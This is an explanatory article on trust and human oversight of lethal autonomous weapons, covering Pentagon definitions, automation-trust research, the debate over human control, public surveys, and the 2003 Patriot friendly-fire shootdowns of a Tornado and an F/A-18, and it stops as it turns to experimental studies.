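# Trust and human oversight in lethal autonomous weapons

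## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does it mean to trust one?

A lethal autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks a target without further human action. Warships have carried simple versions, guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, since the early 1980s. Newer versions use software trained to recognise a tank or an aircraft, and armies want them largely because an enemy can jam the radio link between an ordinary drone and its pilot. Governments have debated autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention since 2014 but still have no agreed definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for the US Congress, reports that about 30 countries want a ban. The United States is not one of them, and its policy, Directive 3000.09, allows the weapons under conditions. The Department of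 Defense (the Pentagon, also called the "Department of War" since September 2025) issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023.

Much of the argument over these weapons is about trust. Many military planners hold that a commander can trust such a weapon only if people reliably control it. Others reply that a weapon with a proven record within set limits deserves trust even when nobody is watching it. Who is right depends a good deal on the meaning of "autonomous" and "trust", and people on both sides use both words in several senses.

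### Selecting and engaging a target

In an attack, a person or machine has to find an object, identify it, track it, choose it as the target, and strike it. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Engagement is the use of force against that target. The department sorts weapons by who or what selects the target.

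A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may also identify potential targets and point them out to the operator, rank the targets already selected, time the shot, and steer itself to the target. This arrangement is commonly called "human in the loop".

An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Here the human is "out of the loop". Within this class the department sets apart the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, whose operator can step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage: "human on the loop". A supervised weapon is still an autonomous one, because it does not wait for anybody's consent. If the operator does nothing, it fires. (The 2012 text had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out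 that the new text drops the adjective but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning stays the same.)

These definitions don't depend on how sophisticated the machine is. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), the drones could correct their flight after losing the pilot's signal and could identify and rank targets by computer vision, but operators picked the final target groups on their screens. The Pentagon's test therefore classes those drones as semi-autonomous, even though it classes a forty-year-old gun that opens fire by fixed rules as autonomous.

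The term "specific target group" is awkward. It covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. In a hard case from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then attack the tanks one by one. If they do, the software judges which tanks in the area belonged to the formation, and it is hard to argue that the operator selected them. The glossary sets no limit on how large, spread out or old a group may be, so the distinction between targets selected by the operator and those selected by the software can seem clear at launch but become unclear during the flight.

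### Four weapons and their categories

Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explained how a radar-homing missile works in an interview with Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026). A pilot who believes there is a legitimate enemy radar ahead launches the missile, which flies a certain distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and Horowitz noted that the radar might be on top of a school. Under the directive, the missile is still semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the radar beforehand. Such "fire and forget" weapons qualify if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the chosen target is the only one in the seeker's view when it switches on. Human selection therefore depends on the crew's discipline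 and intelligence, because the missile cannot distinguish the right radar from a wrong one transmitting nearby.

The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun mounted on ships. When more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that identifies the threats and shoots at them. The Phalanx is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon because the crew can stop it, though they have only seconds to intervene.

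The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, attacks radars as the missile does, but it also searches for them. Its operator chooses the area and the kind of target, and the drone finds the individual radar. Because a kind of target is not a specific target group, the Harpy seems to meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, though Just Security says only that it "arguably" does. The two weapons might dive at the same radar, but only the missile's pilot would have intended to attack that particular one.

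Some present-day loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until there is a target to strike, are semi-autonomous, and others are autonomous. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, but they were semi-autonomous because a person flew them until the final dive. Horowitz described to Schneider how a more independent kind works: the munition flies to an area, turns on its seeker and runs each image through a classifier trained on, for instance, Russian tanks, until it finds a match. Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, reportedly perceives, selects and attacks targets with no operator involved, which would make it clearly autonomous. However, that description comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source on Russian drones.

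### One drone, two categories

The American company Anduril makes two drones, the Altius 600 and 700, that can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups under one person's command. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", meaning that the drone can carry out the whole mission while the operator watches and may interrupt. In a 2023 interview, which Just Security recounts, the company's chief executive described a stricter practice, in which the operator must decide whether to attack or abort once an Altius has found a possible target. The same drone is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in the first case and a semi-autonomous weapon in the second.

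The evidence for this particular drone is only one executive's account of his own product from some years ago, but the general point does not depend on it. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon contains the word "intended", and what a military intends depends on its orders and training. The directive does restrain the obvious abuse, since a weapon built with both modes generally has to pass the approval process for autonomous weapons. But an outsider examining the drone would have trouble telling how its owners use it, so trusting such a machine also means trusting the people who set its mode. Whether Turkish Kargu-2 drones acted autonomously in Libya, for example, is disputed. A 2021 United Nations report described them attacking convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that they had acted autonomously. The manufacturer,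 which designed the Kargu-2 for strikes by a human operator, disputes that.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Psychologists and engineers who studied autopilots and factory controls developed a vocabulary for trust in machines well before the debate over autonomous weapons began. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Applied to weapons, trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system whose failure would do harm. It differs from trustworthiness, which consists of the qualities of the machine that would justify relying on it for a stated task under stated conditions.

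People rely on a system when they switch it on and leave it on. Lee and See insist on separating this behaviour from the attitude of trust, because workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect what people do. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to engage it. A ship's crew facing a dozen missiles may switch on a gun they distrust because the alternative is worse. Soldiers' heavy use of a weapon is therefore poor evidence that they trust it, and no evidence that they should.

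Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and undertrust (which Lee and See call "distrust") falls short of them. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the behaviour that goes with each. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring properly. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene while a malfunctioning navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers.

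Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which designers make more likely when they ignore how rare the real event is. In an invented example, a ship's sensor tracks 10,000 objects, ten of them hostile, and flags all ten along with one per cent of the harmless ones. It raises about 110 alarms, roughly 100 of them false. A crew could reasonably learn to ignore this sensor, but it would then ignore the alarms for the ten hostile objects as well. Parasuraman and Riley add a fourth term, abuse, for cases in which designers and managers automate a function without regard to its effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. In their account, abuse encourages both misuse and disuse.

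Even well-calibrated trust can be too general. Lee and See argue that trust should be specific to a function and a moment, because capability varies with both. A gun that is excellent against missiles over open sea may be dangerous near a civilian air route, and an operator who trusts it equally in both places will be wrong in at least one. Lee and See also distinguish three bases for trust: the machine's performance so far, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. This is a problem for weapons that use trained classifiers, since few operators can follow the process, and performance in one war may be a poor guide to the next.

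Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. It produces errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when they act on its bad advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found the bias in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Automation bias differs slightly from overtrust, because a person may profess little faith in a system and still approve whatever it recommends.

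### Whose trust?

Lee and See wrote mainly about the operator, who has the machine in front of him and may be among those harmed if it fails. At least four other parties must also be willing to rely on an autonomous weapon. The commander orders its use and is responsible for the result. Civilian leaders approve and pay for it, and know it mostly through briefings. Allies allow it onto their territory or fight beside it. The public gives its consent and supplies the soldiers, but sees almost none of the performance data.

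These parties risk different things. In June 2026, US senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about a planned rapid update of Directive 3000.09. The letter opened with the danger to servicemembers, allies and partners (Gallego 2026). The questions his office published included how the new text would prevent friendly fire, what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether an adversary might stage or exploit an accident to deprive the United States of its bases and overflight rights. A weapon that works can therefore become unusable if an ally loses trust in it.

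Writers on autonomous weapons also mean different things by trust. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses the psychologists Malle and Ullman's distinction between performance trust (is it capable and reliable?) and moral trust (is it sincere and ethical?). A targeting system might reliably find and hit enemy vehicles without ever taking account of the civilians standing next to them. Wood imagines a highly lethal attack drone that a regular unit at war trusts because it reliably kills enemies, but that a peacekeeping force finds deeply untrustworthy. The two groups can disagree about trusting the drone even if both are right about what it can do.

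Officials who build the Pentagon's AI systems seem more cautious about them than Hegseth, its civilian head, a difference that came to light in October 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, including some for identifying targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Hegseth has repeatedly dismissed earlier caution about such tools and pressed for speed. However, ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and a team that found no risks at all would be more alarming than one that found some.

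### What is known about American weapons

The United States openly fields defensive weapons that choose their own targets, such as the Phalanx, but it is not publicly known whether it fields offensive ones. The Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit them and that senior officials have not confirmed whether the country has developed or is developing any. Just Security found no reports of their deployment in mid-2026, and interprets the directive to mean that the military does not currently authorise it. That interpretation goes further than the text, which sets out a procedure for approving such weapons but does not show whether any have been approved.

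The closest thing to an official denial is a Pentagon official's statement that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets", reported in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026. Read literally, the statement covers only AI and does not rule out weapons that select targets by older, fixed rules, as the Phalanx does. The story also disclosed an unpublished targeting doctrine, approved in April, which describes current practice as "human in the loop" and adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

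Plans for autonomous weapons are easier to find than the weapons themselves. An Army memorandum of October 2026, which the National Law Review summarises in *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, orders faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028. The Pentagon also wants an Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by October 2027. But the mission statement that Vincent (2026) quotes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* is about building unmanned systems cheaply and in quantity. It does not specify who selects the targets, and an unmanned system may well be semi-autonomous or remote-controlled. Some members of Congress may know more than the public, since the law requires the defence secretary to report to the defence committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment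 of lethal autonomous weapons.

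## Why do military planners say that trust depends on human control?

Planners who make trust depend on human control seldom set out their reasoning in full. Official studies, an officer's essay and a senator's letter each supply parts of it, and together they make roughly this argument:

1. A commander answers for the force his unit uses, including whatever force a machine applies on his orders.
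2. He will therefore not willingly use a weapon that he can neither predict nor stop.
3. Human control supplies both prediction and a remedy. People who choose the target know roughly what the weapon will hit, and people who can interrupt it can limit the damage when they turn out to be wrong.
4. Without human control, commanders will leave the weapon unused or use it recklessly.

Someone with no moral objection to autonomous weapons could accept all of this, because an army gains little from a weapon that its officers refuse to switch on. Most of the dispute is about whether prediction and a remedy require human control, or might come from good engineering or a small search area.

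### The officer who gives the order

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers saw movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight to a ricochet. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) recalls telling his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

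An officer who expects to say that after a mistake will want to know what he is accepting before he lets software fire. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Schneider that American law and treaty obligations also require human responsibility for the use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow, a radar-guided missile or an autonomous weapon. Horowitz disagrees with the planners about control. Both sides accept that the commander answers for the weapon, but they differ on what he needs before he can responsibly use it.

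Ramos thinks he needs to keep the decision to kill, but he writes that software that combined his sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. He also accepts that weapons which choose their own targets may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little for a sensor to confuse. He objects to using them in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers infer which from behaviour and context, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. Ramos argues that more data and computing power will not close this gap, because the machine lacks judgement.

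Ramos's own story partly undermines that conclusion. A trained officer exercised the judgement that Ramos wants to preserve, and every source supported that judgement, but two people on the officer's own side were wounded. Human control settled who would answer for the error but did not prevent it. Heller (2023), in a law-journal article on "killer robots", argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Ramos could reply that a machine with the same intercepts and sightings would have fired too, and sooner. That may well be true, but it shows only that the machine would have done no better.

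### Prediction and a remedy

The fullest official discussion of trust and control is *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US defence secretary independent advice. The report dealt with unmanned vehicles in general and only partly with weapons. The Pentagon had asked for ways to use autonomy more aggressively, and the board found that the armed forces were underusing proven functions they already had, including automatic take-off and landing, navigation between waypoints and automatic return to base after a lost radio link.

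The board blamed poor design and hurried deployment. Units often learned to use the vehicles in combat, with little chance to practice beforehand, and the software was complex enough to behave in ways nobody had planned for. The board concluded that, for commanders and operators, these problems amounted to a lack of trust that the autonomous functions would work as intended in every situation.

The board thought some of the distrust was misplaced. It wrote that the word "autonomy" led some military leaders to imagine computers acting without control, although human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". The board meant this as reassurance, and it is close to the planners' claim that control makes trust possible. But it also creates a difficulty for the planners, because if people supervised all these vehicles and operators still distrusted them, supervision alone had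 not produced trust. Presumably the operators wanted to know what the software would do next, and the power to override it was not enough.

Four years later the Defense Science Board (2016) put trust at the centre of a second study. It asked designers to make a system trustworthy for its missions, and also to make sure that people could tell, once the system was in the field, whether it was still working reliably and within its "envelope of competence". If it was not, somebody had to be able to act. The board listed the qualities that make this possible:

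- **Observability:** the system's human and machine teammates can see its state and what it is doing.
- **Predictability:** it gives them enough advance signs to anticipate what it will do.
- **Directability:** they can intervene, correct it or end its actions in time.
- **Auditability:** it keeps a record of the reasoning behind its actions that people can understand afterwards.

Most people use "control" to mean directability. The board wanted it because something will go wrong "sooner or later", but it helps only if the supervisor notices the problem in time, and accidents and experiments give some reason to doubt that supervisors will. Predictability is harder to design. An autonomous system may have different sensors from its human teammates and may reason very differently, so it can act on an understanding of the battlefield that they do not share. The board gave an example from civil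 aviation. In many of the automation-related airliner accidents of the 1990s, the pilots had controls but did not understand that the flight computer had a different goal from theirs, such as breaking off the landing while they tried to stay on the approach path.

The board expected most autonomous combat systems to act under a field commander's direct oversight, and said that they should. It also thought oversight could make the systems more useful. An operator "on the loop" could take advantage of an opportunity by permitting an action outside the system's designed limits, or in circumstances its designers had not considered. A commander may therefore accept more autonomy in a weapon if he can decide such cases as they arise instead of having to settle them all in advance.

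These arguments don show that control is the only route to trust. The board treated directability as one quality among several, and the planners assume that a commander will refuse a weapon he can neither predict nor stop. Taken literally, this means a commander might accept a weapon so predictable that nobody needs to stop it.

### Unused or used recklessly

The prediction that commanders will leave untrusted weapons unused has decent support, since the 2012 study found this happening with functions much less alarming than target selection. The evidence for recklessness is weaker, and the 2016 study comes closest to providing it. The board wrote that without trust, forces would not adopt autonomous systems "except in extreme cases such as missions that cannot otherwise be performed". A unit that keeps a weapon in reserve for such cases gets little practice with it and has to learn its limits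 during an emergency. Something similar had already happened with the hurriedly deployed vehicles in the earlier study, which units used in ways their developers had not anticipated. The board admired the units' ingenuity but also reported that more autonomous platforms had brought new ways of failing, and that these had shown up in friendly-fire deaths.

A force can also use its weapons recklessly because it trusts its systems too much, even if it never loses control of them. Schneider introduces the Horowitz interview by saying that the real danger is less killer drones than generals who over-trust their dashboards. A general who approves a list of targets because the screen looks authoritative is in full control of the weapons but may still be using them recklessly. The 2016 study also warns that both over-trust and under-trust lead people to misapply autonomous systems.

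### Friendly fire and foreign bases

Soldiers have their own reason to want a remedy, because they are often nearest to the weapon. In his letter of 12 June 2026, Senator Gallego extended this concern from the safety of troops to the reach of American power. A week earlier, a presidential memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, with the stated aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego argued that the existing procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits, can be stopped and resist an enemy's attempts to manipulate them.

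Gallego warned that if weaker safeguards led to a deadly accident, the host government might restrict or revoke American access to its bases or airspace. That prospect gives an adversary a motive to cause an accident by manipulating a system that the Pentagon fielded in haste. An enemy that could not destroy an air base might get it closed by tricking an American weapon into hitting a nearby village. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons stationed in or passing through their territory, and how regularly.

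*Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), an academic article on the politics of military robotics, likewise treats allies' confidence in each other's systems as a condition of success. The concern is reasonable, but Gallego's letter gives no example of a country closing a base or its airspace over an autonomous weapon. His argument also doesn't depend wholly on somebody being able to stop the weapon, which is one of several safeguards he lists. Geographical limits and resistance to tampering would also protect the village, even with nobody watching. An ally's consent may depend more on whether it believes what Washington tells it than on how the weapon works.

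### The homing missile objection

The best-known objection to the planners is that armed forces already trust weapons that nobody controls after launch. Horowitz points to the radar-homing missile and to the autonomous weapons that, by his count, about 40 militaries have fielded. He considers modern guided weapons much better than the area bombing of the Second World War because they are more accurate and generally kill fewer civilians. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, which the Defense Science Board quoted in 2016, similarly states that homing munitions can let the user strike military objectives with greater discrimination and less risk of incidental harm.

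Horowitz's test for a new autonomous weapon is whether it is at least as good as existing weapons. He expects militaries to apply the test honestly because the people whose lives depend on weapons want them to work more than anyone else does, and an unreliable or unsafe weapon does not work well. This argument is persuasive for failures that endanger the user or the mission, but less so for failures that harm only bystanders. For example, a munition that destroyed nine enemy tanks and a civilian bus would still have performed fairly well by a narrow military standard.

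Defenders of control can reasonably reply that the missile searches a small area for a short time, so what the pilot knew at launch is still mostly true when it arrives. A loitering munition may search a much larger area for hours, and meanwhile a refugee column or a friendly unit can move in. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that an object the seeker would mistake for its target appears in any given square kilometre once in 1,000 hours on average. A missile that searches two square kilometres for one minute has about one chance in 30,000 of encountering such an object. A munition with the same seeker that searches 100 square kilometres for two hours has a chance of about 18 per cent. The risk depends on area multiplied by time, which is 6,000 times as large for the munition. A good record with missiles is therefore weak evidence of how the munition will perform, even if the two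 share a seeker.

Modern AI adds to the problem because it lets armies use autonomy in more kinds of situations. According to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), autonomy itself is an old issue, and the urgent one is the spread of modern AI into a wider set of operational contexts than those of "earlier, more bounded autonomous systems".

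The reply defeats the claim that missiles prove any autonomous weapon trustworthy. But it also gives something away. If a small area and a short flight make the missile acceptable, then people can trust a weapon they cannot recall, as long as somebody sets tight limits and knows what is inside them. Several writers take this route:

- Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, urges the Pentagon not to fixate on what an operator can do after activating the weapon, and to define the human judgement it expects throughout the engagement process.
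- Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, relies on responsible design, control measures and experienced operators who know the law, and expects the weapons then to improve the ethical use of force.
- *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, an article in a journal of military ethics, contends that unreliability should affect how, when and where forces use such a weapon but supports no blanket conclusion about all of them.

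Whether these writers reject the planners' argument depends on what "control" includes. A pilot exercises a great deal of control before launch by picking the radar, checking the surroundings and timing the shot. If those decisions count, the missile is consistent with the planners' argument, but if control means the power to intervene after launch, the missile is a counterexample, at least for weapons with similarly narrow limits. States also disagree about what control means. McFarland, in *Reconciling Trust and Control* (2022), observes that some link it closely to a person's direct involvement in operating the weapon, while others stress that a state's control over force is spread across many people and institutions. He adds that the idea of relying on trust in the system itself is almost absent from talks on regulation.

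### Trusting a machine and trusting a soldier

Armies also rely on people whom nobody controls from moment to moment. Under "mission command", a leader states the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and trusts subordinates to decide the rest. This approach goes back to the Prussian army, and NATO has made it its overall philosophy of command. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) apply it to robots in *Meaningful Human Command*. They argue that "meaningful human control", the standard many states and campaigners favour, assumes that a machine has little autonomy and that its commander micromanages it. They would replace it with meaningful human command, under which people direct capable machines more as they direct subordinates.

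If a captain can trust a lieutenant who is out of radio contact, perhaps he can trust a machine in the same position. Hepworth and colleagues ask whether machines can satisfy the principles of mission command, and for several of the principles they answer "Yes and No", depending on the context. The Australian doctrine they use requires mutual trust between commander and subordinate, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a machine to trust its commander.

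In *Trust but Verify*, the philosophers Roff and Danks (2018) explain why the comparison with a lieutenant is difficult. One type of trust rests only on the trustee's predictability or reliability and suits artefacts of all kinds. Another type, interpersonal trust, rests on understanding the trustee's values, beliefs and dispositions. In slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call these thin and thick trust. Thin trust means knowing what the trustee will do and holds only in familiar circumstances, while thick trust means knowing why the trustee acts, so it carries over to new ones.

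Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle, but they need thick trust in one another because a battlefield changes quickly and training cannot cover everything that might happen. Roff and Danks argue that a truly autonomous weapon fits neither kind of trust. It can behave in new ways even in a familiar setting, so soldiers cannot be sure what it will do. It has no human beliefs or desires, so they are unlikely to know why it does it. Paradoxically, at least for the near future, the more autonomous the weapon is, the less soldiers can trust it. They trust the homing missile easily because it is equipment with a narrow task, for which thin trust is enough.

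Roff and Danks's argument applies only to machines that respond to shifts in context and make plans beyond an immediate goal, which their slides place in the near future. The Phalanx gun follows fixed rules, and a crew can learn what it does. The same may be true of a munition that searches for one model of tank in one valley. Thin trust in such weapons remains possible, and it depends on how well the makers have shown that the weapons are reliable.

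For the more capable machines, Roff and Danks propose changes in how armies prepare. A specialist soldier could act as the weapon's handler, much as soldiers handle military dogs. Whole units could train with it from boot camp onwards or on low-stakes missions. A new development and purchasing process could make sure that everybody understands what the weapon is and what it is for. The Defense Science Board had similar ideas in 2016: it suggested giving operators a machine's training history, comparable to a colleague's service record and rank, and having people and machines rehearse missions together. These remedies build understanding. An army could adopt all of them and still have a weapon that nobody can call back, so Roff and Danks support the planners' worry about prediction more than their insistence on control. (A dog handler, admittedly, can usually call off the dog.)

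### Surveys of trust and support

The planners' argument is partly a claim about how people behave, which surveys should be able to test. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) found that trust within the armed forces, whose willingness matters most, was underdeveloped and significantly under-researched. It also found that public opposition to lethal systems falls significantly when survey questions give a context and avoid the language of life and death or of humans "out of the loop". Such surveys therefore partly measure reactions to their wording.

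Much larger data on the public arrived in 2026. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people online that January, 1,000 in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses varied in lethality and in how much the machine decided:

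| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies potential targets for future air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests attack options during combat |
| Autonomous | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

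In every country, people rated lethal uses lower on average than non-lethal ones, with the widest gaps in Europe and smaller ones in China and Taiwan. They rated the autonomous lethal system lowest of the six. Support fell as the machine took over more of the decision, and the drop from "human in the loop" to full autonomy was steeper for lethal uses. People preferred human involvement, but the autonomous lethal system's average rating was below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, and the remark about Britain makes sense only with that figure.) In the other eight countries, people did not, on balance, reject the system.

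The fall in support cannot be attributed solely to removing human oversight, because the uses also differ in other ways, such as whether the system suggests an attack or carries one out. None of the six uses is a weapon that fires by itself while an operator stands ready to stop it, so the survey cannot show how much the operator's power to stop it would add to support. The survey also asked what people find appropriate, not what they would rely on. The autonomous item described a *defence* system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive one would have met stronger principled opposition.

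They also looked at what kind of person supports military AI. The best predictor by far was a belief that AI benefits society. Across the six uses together, its standardised coefficient was 0.63, which means that people one standard deviation higher in that belief were 0.63 of a standard deviation higher in support. Principled opposition to machines that make life-and-death decisions had a coefficient of only −0.02. For the autonomous lethal system alone, that opposition mattered more, at −0.17, but belief in AI's benefits was still a much stronger predictor, at 0.74. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may fear what an adversary would do with the technology and want their own side to have it too, but a survey taken at a single moment cannot confirm this.

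## Do human supervisors catch the machine's mistakes?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American air-defence units twice failed to notice in time that their system was wrong, and killed three airmen on their own side. Later experiments suggest that people often follow bad advice from a machine, although a recent study found army cadets harder to mislead than civilians of about the same age.

### The British Tornado

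The weapon in both accidents was the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the Patriot on and off for more than 35 years when he described its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

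Late on 22 March 2003 a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, gives the sequence:

1. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the system began to track the Tornado. The symbol on the radar screen meant an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at the crew.
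2. The battery sent an electronic challenge, called "identification friend or foe" (IFF), which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. No answer came.
3. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage.
4. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. They launched.

The symbol was wrong because the criteria in the Patriot's computer were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado beginning its descent fitted them. According to the inquiry, the Army should have narrowed them to the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado did not answer the challenge because its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, and nothing in the cockpit warned the airmen. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded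 it.

Nearly everything the crew knew about the Tornado came from the system they were supposed to supervise. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry concluded that they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had that picture.

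They might still have saved the aircraft by waiting. The Tornado's flight path was changing, and the inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified it if the crew had delayed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but its training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and not on spotting false alarms. (The Cove, an Australian Army website, states that three minutes passed between the misclassification and the Tornado's destruction. That is compatible with a minute for the decision, since the missile also needed time to fly.)

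The American investigation found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The case is awkward for advocates of human supervision because the crew followed procedure. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns, one of its four cases, to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy systems and develop software contribute to accidents. The overly broad criteria fit that argument well, because somebody had programmed them long before the crew used the system.

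### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted someone to check before the system fired. According to Hawley, units left the Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

Then interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order removed the last barrier to firing, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley writes that the director either did not know this or forgot it in the heat of the moment. There was no ballistic missile, and when the interceptor switched on its own seeker near the target's expected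 position, it found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The Register (2004) reported that the pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*.

The standby rule was a fairly strict form of human control, since nothing could happen without a human order. It failed because the person giving the order did not understand what the order would do. The Defense Science Board's demand that people be able to see a machine's state and predict its next action applies almost exactly here.

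An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair because the board judged with hindsight, and the crews in both accidents did what their training and their commanders had taught them to do. He also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an F/A-18. Hawley isn't a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army in 1992 against relying on automatic mode, without success. By his recollection, a senior member of the investigating team later told him that his old paper had predicted everything that happened.

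### Boredom and panic

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people find it very hard to stay alert when nothing unusual happens for long periods. A system that keeps working correctly makes this worse, because its operators stop making checks that seem unnecessary. When something does go wrong, a person who has only been watching takes longer to notice and understand the problem than one who has been running the system by hand.

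The Army made the problem worse after the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War by putting less experienced people in the crews and training them less. Much of the training was rote drills. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever the rules require. American air-defence systems had for years been required to operate under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in his experience officials considered the requirement met if there was a person at the console.

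### Experiments with civilians

Two accidents cannot show how often supervisors fail. Experiments can count failures, but their participants are rarely soldiers and nobody is in danger.

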